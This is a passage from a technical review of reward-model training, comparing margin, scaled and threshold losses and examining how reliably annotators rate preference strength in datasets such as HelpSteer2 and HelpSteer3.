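| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin (Meta) | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled (NVIDIA) | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Target probabilities (Apple) | 73.8 | 59.9 |
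| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |

Learned thresholds beat the margin loss by 3.1 points on RewardBench, with gains in five of the six combinations and a tie in the other. The standard error of that gain, estimated from its variation across the six, is about 0.8. On RM-Bench the gain is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.9, and the margin loss did better in two of the six. The advantage is therefore fairly convincing on RewardBench but uncertain on RM-Bench.

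The older losses are harder to rank. The scaled loss scored higher than the margin loss on RewardBench and lower on RM-Bench, but both differences could be due to chance, so NVIDIA's finding that weighting works better than shifting doesn't clearly hold for smaller models. Apple's loss did worse than the margin loss in four of the six combinations on RewardBench, although Apple reported the opposite from its own tests. Apple gave no figures, so it is unclear whether the data, the model or the margins explain the conflicting results.

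Each result comes from a single run, and all runs used the same random seed. Training also lasted an unusually long eight passes over the data, though Afsharrad and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Meta and NVIDIA both stopped after one pass because more led to overfitting. The extra passes might do more harm with a loss that keeps pushing scores apart than with one that stops at a threshold.

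Ties may also have contributed. The HelpSteer2 training set used here has 8,677 examples, about as many as NVIDIA would have had if it had kept the comparisons that averaged to zero. An ordered logit can learn from these ties that two responses should have similar scores, but the margin loss requires one response to be preferred, so ties provide no useful training signal.

The main results also leave out the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which Afsharrad and colleagues compare with their method only once, using Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2. The Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors on RewardBench, and the model with learned thresholds made 282. When the Bradley–Terry model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.8 higher on average, compared with 0.5 for learned thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues consider the size of the errors more important than their number, because a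 reward model that is confidently wrong can badly mislead reinforcement learning.

The fall in the number of errors is good evidence for using the labels in some form. The fall in their size is weaker evidence, because the penalty on the thresholds limits every score gap, whether the ranking is right or wrong, while Bradley–Terry gaps can keep growing through eight training passes. Dividing each error by that model's typical gap would have given a fairer comparison.

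### How precise the labels need to be

One of the paper's side experiments bears more directly on how useful strength labels are. Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted the labels in HelpSteer2 and trained their best method on the altered data. In one version they moved labels up or down by one level at random, so that "better" became either "slightly better" or "much better". In the other they replaced labels with random ones, which could also reverse the preference.

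| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench, moved by one level | RewardBench, replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving every label by one level made no difference to accuracy, but replacing half of them at random lowered it by almost nine points. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on knowing which response is better and very little on whether the annotator's rating was exactly right. Afsharrad and colleagues present this as robustness, but it also suggests that the finer distinctions between levels add little.

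This result doesn't show that preference strength is useless, because the shifted labels still roughly separate strong preferences from weak ones. After the shift, a "much better" pair is labelled either "much better" or "better", and a "slightly better" pair is labelled "better" or a tie. Llama 3's filter used only a rough separation. The scores in the middle column also rise and fall by up to four points with no pattern, which suggests that single runs can vary considerably at this model size.

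The labels matter more when the aim is to predict strength. On 448 test examples, the model with learned thresholds predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to the scores of models already trained with the older losses. The one trained with the margin loss came within one level only 49% of the time. They conclude that a model has to learn the thresholds and the scores together.

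Overfitting could also explain much of this. The margin model was within one level on 78% of the training examples, but on the test examples it did worse than always answering "tie" would. That answer would be within one level about 55% of the time, because about 22% of comparisons in NVIDIA's data average to a tie and another 33% to "slightly better" in one direction or the other. Thresholds fitted to gaps that a model has partly memorised are likely to be wrong for new pairs. Still, this is a poor result for a term that Meta introduced to make the score gap reflect how different two responses are.

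### One margin for every pair

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at Skywork AI trained Gemma-2-27B on about 80,000 preference pairs with eight losses. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss had the highest RewardBench average, at 93.8, which seems to count against margins in general.

Two of the alternatives contained a margin. The hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), pushes the scores apart with constant force until the gap reaches m. It scored 93.3. The margin mean squared error, (Δ − m)², pulls every gap towards m, narrowing any that are wider, and scored 92.3. Both used the same m for every pair, which gave the reward model no information about which pairs differ more, so the experiment doesn't test strength labels. Liu and colleagues didn't try Llama 2's margin loss.

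The hinge loss's half-point deficit is also small. When Liu and colleagues removed pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench and retrained with Bradley–Terry, the score rose by the same amount, to 94.3, although removing overlap would normally be expected to lower it.

The focal loss, in another row of their table, is more relevant to NVIDIA's results. It multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more certain of the right ranking, which concentrates training on mistakes even more than usual. It scored 93.6, slightly below Bradley–Terry. If the scaled loss worked because it penalizes mistakes more heavily, the focal loss should have improved on Bradley–Terry too. This strengthens the case that the scaled loss works by treating some labels as more reliable than others.

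Skywork's larger gains came from selecting data. The same base model scored 92.6 when trained on the 378,000 pairs from which Liu and colleagues chose their 80,000, and 88.1 when trained on another group's collection of 700,000. Most of Liu and colleagues' pairs came with scores from an existing reward model. They ranked pairs by the average of the two responses' scores, not by the difference, which would correspond to a filter on preference strength like Llama 3's. Evidently, pairs can be worth removing for reasons that a strength label wouldn't show.

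### Strength estimated by models

Many preference datasets have no strength labels. In 2024, two groups each tried using models to add them to Anthropic data that recorded only which response people chose.

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 rate preference pairs on four levels modelled on Llama 2's, down to "negligibly better/unsure". They then trained a reward model with Llama 2's margin loss. It was more accurate than a model trained without the margin, scoring 65.6% against 64.3% on the pairs GPT-4 had rated and 61.7% against 60.8% on the dataset's own test set. Both gains are larger than Meta's average of half a point, but the paper gives no error ranges. The test-set result is more useful because it measures the reward model's agreement with people.

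Qin and colleagues also proposed a margin that needs no ratings. For each batch of training pairs, they calculate the reward model's average score gap. Pairs with a smaller gap than average get that average as their margin, and the rest get none. Meta gave the largest margins to the pairs that people found most different, while this method gives margins only to the pairs that the model currently separates least, so two nearly identical basil answers would get one.

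Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, estimated the strength of each preference by training ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders and averaging the ten score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. Two responses that both asked what kind of running the user had in mind got an average gap of 0.003. For about a quarter of the pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even after training on the annotator's choice.

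The estimates were a good guide to which choices to trust. GPT-4 agreed with the original choice for 96% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest estimated strength, 54% of pairs with estimates near zero, and 16% of the 500 lowest pairs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data, ordered by estimated strength. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the choices in the lowest two tenths made that data useful for training.

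They also used the estimates as margins, with less clear results. On the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, the margin by itself brought only minor improvement, which they attributed to the gaps already being wide. Meta's gain had been largest on strong preferences. Across the whole dataset, they report that adding a margin improved the reward model, but the model later overfit the wrong labels, much as the one without a margin did.

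The same division appeared in reinforcement learning. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran PPO with each reward model, without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The chat model drifted away quickly and erratically late in training with both the ordinary reward model and the one that had only a margin. It drifted at a steady rate with the reward models for which they had reversed or softened the doubtful choices. This is one of the few experiments in which a reward model trained with a margin was then used for PPO.

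That is odd if they used Llama 2's formula. An estimated strength can be negative, unlike Meta's labels, and a margin of −5.9, the value for one of their examples, would reduce the size of the gradient with respect to the score difference to 0.003 when the two scores are equal. The margin alone would then have almost eliminated the influence of the worst labels. But in the loss as printed, the margin is outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training. It is unclear which version they ran, so their results for the margin deserve less confidence than their results for correcting labels.

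Whether estimates like these could replace human ratings depends on the use. They have an advantage in finding unreliable choices, because an annotator who misreads the question may confidently rate the wrong answer "much better". A filter based on that rating would keep the pair, but most of the ten models trained on everyone's choices can still score the right answer higher. The estimates also require no extra annotation.

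The ten models' score gaps are a weaker substitute for a measure of how much better a response is, because the models were trained only on choices. The gaps reflect how consistently people would choose a response, not how much better they think it is. GPT-4 can be asked to rate the size of the difference directly, which avoids this problem, but the reward model then learns GPT-4's judgment of what matters.

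NVIDIA's data allows a partial comparison of direct strength ratings with a substitute. Its annotators graded each response for helpfulness before comparing the two, and the difference between the grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength label. Yet when Wang and colleagues built preference pairs from those differences and trained with the scaled loss, the regression model's score fell from 93.0 to 92.9, while training on the direct comparisons raised it to 93.7. The direct comparisons evidently contained information that the grades lacked, but it may not have been strength. In 45.5% of the cases where two responses had the same grade, annotators still consistently preferred one of them, so the direct comparisons also supplied choices that the grades couldn't. To isolate the value of the strength ratings, NVIDIA would have to keep its annotators' choices and replace only the strengths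 with estimates from ten models or from GPT-4.

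## How consistently annotators rate strength

A margin can carry no more information than the rating it is based on. If two people would rate the same pair differently, or one person would change their rating a few days later, the margin passes that noise on to the reward model. The same is true of a weight or a filter based on the rating.

### Strength and certainty

A rating can mean how much better the chosen response is, or how sure the annotator is about the choice. Suppose two answers to the basil question differ only in their advice on watering, and one answer's advice would kill the plant. The difference is large, but an annotator who has never grown basil can't tell which answer is better. If two answers differ only by one spelling mistake, the annotator is sure which is better, but the difference is tiny.

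Llama 2's lowest level, "negligibly better/unsure", covers both pairs and gives both a margin of zero, even though annotators choose reliably on the spelling pair and almost at random on the watering pair. Llama 3's scale omits the word "unsure", so it has no level that fits the watering pair.

Some choices may not reflect how strongly annotators prefer a response or how certain they are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes respond without any underlying preference, and that the field has no tools yet for distinguishing these responses from weak or stable preferences.

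NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference define the levels by how much better one response is than the other, and tell annotators to search the internet when they are unsure what is correct. If two responses disagree about how to water basil and only one is correct, an annotator who looks it up should rate that one "much better". An annotator who guesses may give the wrong response the same rating, and the rating doesn't show whether the annotator checked. NVIDIA had several annotators rate each pair, so it could detect some of these cases.

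### Agreement among NVIDIA's annotators

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators' ratings of the same items. It squares the distance between the two ratings, so a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. It then compares the average with what chance would produce if each annotator kept the same mix of ratings but assigned them to items at random:

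κ = 1 − (average squared distance observed) / (average squared distance expected by chance).

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. NVIDIA's annotators chose among six ratings, three strengths in each direction.

| Ratings included | Kappa | Disagreement as a share of chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.489 | 51% |
| After removing outlying ratings and widely split comparisons | 0.843 | 16% |
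| After also dropping comparisons that average to zero | 0.878 | 12% |

The 0.489 figure is the best guide to how consistent a single annotator's ratings are with others'. Wang and colleagues call it moderate and conclude that it is hard to get annotators to agree on direction and strength. The two higher figures describe ratings that NVIDIA selected for their agreement. If three of five annotators rated response A "much better" and the other two rated response B "much better", NVIDIA's procedure would keep the three most similar ratings and record a unanimous "much better" for A. With five ratings, the rule against widely split ratings can never remove a comparison, because at least three ratings must favour the same response and those three differ by at most two points.

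Dropping the comparisons that average to about zero then removes every remaining disagreement about which response is better. Opposite ratings can pass the earlier rule only if both are "slightly better", and any such mix averages to about zero. So in every comparison behind the 0.878, the ratings NVIDIA kept favour the same response.

The cleaning can produce a high kappa even from random ratings. If three annotators rated every pair at random, a quarter of the pairs would remain after cleaning, and kappa on those pairs would be 0.86, or 0.77 if the calculation treats "slightly better" for A and "slightly better" for B as one level apart instead of two. NVIDIA's cleaning removed only about 30% of comparisons, compared with the 75% that random ratings would lose, so its annotators were clearly not guessing. The share removed is better evidence of their agreement than the final kappa is.

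The random example also shows that kappa mostly reflects direction here, since its surviving ratings agree on which response is better but their strengths are unrelated. If the three strengths are equally common, a kappa of 0.878 corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.15 for strength alone, or 0.47 with the other way of counting levels. Even these figures describe the most similar ratings NVIDIA could find for each pair.

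The averaged ratings carry information about strength. Their correlation with the differences in helpfulness grades is 0.90, though much of that comes from the ratings and grades favoring the same response. The sizes of the differences are better evidence, since 93.4% of the strongest preferences went with a difference of three or four points on the five-point helpfulness scale, while 58.0% of slight preferences went with a difference of one. However, the annotators had just given those grades and may have chosen a strength to match them. Grades from a separate group would have been a better test.

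*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for NVIDIA's next dataset, which had over 40,000 comparisons. This figure was also calculated after similar cleaning, and the same caution applies.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* used the individual ratings in that dataset to test whether stronger preferences are more reliable. It set aside one annotator at a time and looked at comparisons in which the others agreed on direction. The remaining annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time when their average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher. The paper warns that this doesn't mean annotators always agreed on strong preferences. The cleaning probably guarantees the 100%, because the data contains about three ratings per comparison, presumably the ones NVIDIA kept, and among those an opposing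 vote can remain only if all the others are "slightly better".

### Different habits with the same scale

Annotators can also agree about a pair but use the scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from Scale AI rated responses to general, science and coding prompts, and their ratings cluster around "better" for one response or the other. Annotators from another company, Translated, rated responses to multilingual prompts, and their ratings cluster around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, since they came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the responses differed less.

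Neither explanation fits all of NVIDIA's data. Scale AI also annotated HelpSteer2-Preference, where the ratings cluster around zero. The coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones, but their ratings cluster around "better". If the difference comes partly from annotators' habits, a margin would require wider score gaps for code than for French or Korean without good reason, and a filter like Llama 3's would discard more of the multilingual data.

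Individual habits can vary even more. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) studied aesthetic judgements and found that the share of extreme scores, 1 or 5 on a five-point scale, ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. These scores were for single items, so they are only analogous to strength labels. But when the annotators compared pairs, their share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, which suggests that people differ in how large a difference they need to see before preferring one item.

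An annotator's tendency to give high or low strength ratings matters more for a filter than for a margin. Under Llama 2's large margin, an annotator who always picks the top level has less than twice the influence of one who always picks the lowest. Llama 3's filter keeps all of the first annotator's pairs and drops all of the second's, so the reward model learns the preferences of people who give high ratings.

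One remedy is to compare an annotator's ratings only with that annotator's other ratings. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking in the gaps between its scores for the two responses, so labels such as "slightly better" don't need to be assigned numbers.

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the rating scale with a question about which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. They argue that people who agree on the better response may still give inconsistent scores. The model's current score gap on the weaker pair then serves as the margin for the stronger one. They tested this with judgements from language models, so the results don't show whether people answer the question more consistently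 than they rate strength.

### The cost of a rating

Kaufmann and colleagues note that collecting strength ratings takes extra annotation effort, but none of the studies discussed here, including theirs, gives a figure for the time or money a rating adds. The extra effort is probably small, because the annotator has already read the conversation and both responses and only has to pick a level.

Reliable ratings cost much more. NVIDIA asked three to five people to judge each pair and explain their choice in writing, and the same money could have paid for one judgement each on several times as many pairs. Each judgement in Chittepu and colleagues' method requires an annotator to consider two prompts and four responses, and by default the method uses twice as many judgements as there are preference pairs.

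Kaufmann and colleagues compared several ways of measuring preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair and called their preference clear or slight. Using these stated strengths raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over the Bradley–Terry loss, a gain that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Using agreement among the four annotators instead raised it by 3.0 points. Both results are averages over 30 training runs, so they are firmer evidence than most comparisons of strength labels.

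The result suggests that knowing how consistently people choose a response is more useful than knowing how strongly one person says they prefer it. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the stated strengths had only two levels, and one was much more common than the other. This limited the rankings that Kaufmann and colleagues could build from them.

Agreement is also expensive to measure. Using it, the reward model matched the Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs, but hiring four annotators per pair costs more than that saves, unless a developer wanted them anyway. The time an annotator takes to choose could replace agreement at no extra cost, since faster choices often indicate stronger preferences. It worked poorly on MultiPref, perhaps because annotators were also answering other questions while being timed.

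### Keeping or discarding close pairs

Llama 3's filter has a single boundary, between "better" and "slightly better". The case for the filter requires only that choices rated above the boundary be more reliable on the whole than choices rated below it, so it doesn't matter if annotators confuse the two levels above or the two below.

There is reasonable evidence that annotators are more consistent about strong preferences than slight ones. Touvron and colleagues state that Llama 2's annotators agreed more often on distinct responses than on similar ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They favoured the same response in 34 of 46 cases where they had first called it "much better" (74%), and in 17 of 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%). They could also answer "about the same", so the other 41% of slight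 preferences were not all reversals. The gap between the two rates is about 1.4 times its standard error, so the study is too small to settle the question. The paper then tested its models only on the "much better" pairs.

HelpSteer2-Preference contains another sign that slight preferences are less reliable. Annotators favoured the second response shown in 56% of slight preferences but only 52% of stronger ones. Wang and colleagues note that better models may have written more of the second responses, but this should have tilted the stronger preferences at least as much. A tendency to favour the response read last would instead mainly affect pairs that are close in quality.

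Contradictory choices on close pairs can also harm a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes pairs so ambiguous or subjective that even trained annotators struggled to choose with confidence. In the paper's early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting.

The argument against discarding close pairs is that a chat model produces more of them as it improves, as Llama 2's later batches showed. Rejection sampling also uses the reward model to choose among many similar responses to one prompt, and training only on pairs with a clear difference gives it few examples of such choices.

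Collecting more votes on close pairs would be expensive. Suppose an annotator has an 80% chance of picking the response most people prefer on a clear pair and a 60% chance on a close one. A close pair would then need a majority vote of 17 annotators to be as reliable as one annotator's choice on a clear pair. A reward model can also learn from many similar close pairs with one vote each, but a filter removes those pairs too.

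Chittepu and colleagues trained one version of their method with every preference represented equally and another in which strong preferences appeared more often. With Llama-3.2-3B, the equal version was more accurate on held-out pairs, 80.0% against 71.1%, because it ranked more of the close pairs correctly, though fewer of the clear ones. But the equal version's responses were worse, beating ordinary DPO's in 57.8% of comparisons judged by a larger reward model, against 62.4% for the version that favoured strong preferences. This supports giving close pairs less weight, but Chittepu and colleagues didn't test removing them, and their preference strengths came from language models' scores, not from people.

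Developers can also select pairs by how much annotators disagree instead of how strong the preference is. NVIDIA's cleaning keeps a slight preference when the annotators agree on it, so it would keep the spelling pair, which Llama 3's filter would probably discard. If annotators guessed in different directions on the watering pair, NVIDIA's cleaning would often discard it, but Llama 3's filter would keep it whenever a single annotator guessed confidently. Some ambiguous pairs may not need discarding. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that writing down what counts as better for each pair improved language models' annotations and helped avoid conflicting preferences.

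A cheaper option for a developer with one annotator per pair would be to ask the annotator separately how much better the preferred response is and how sure they are. The developer could then use the first answer to set the margin and the second to filter out uncertain labels, although the filter would still miss wrong labels from confident annotators.
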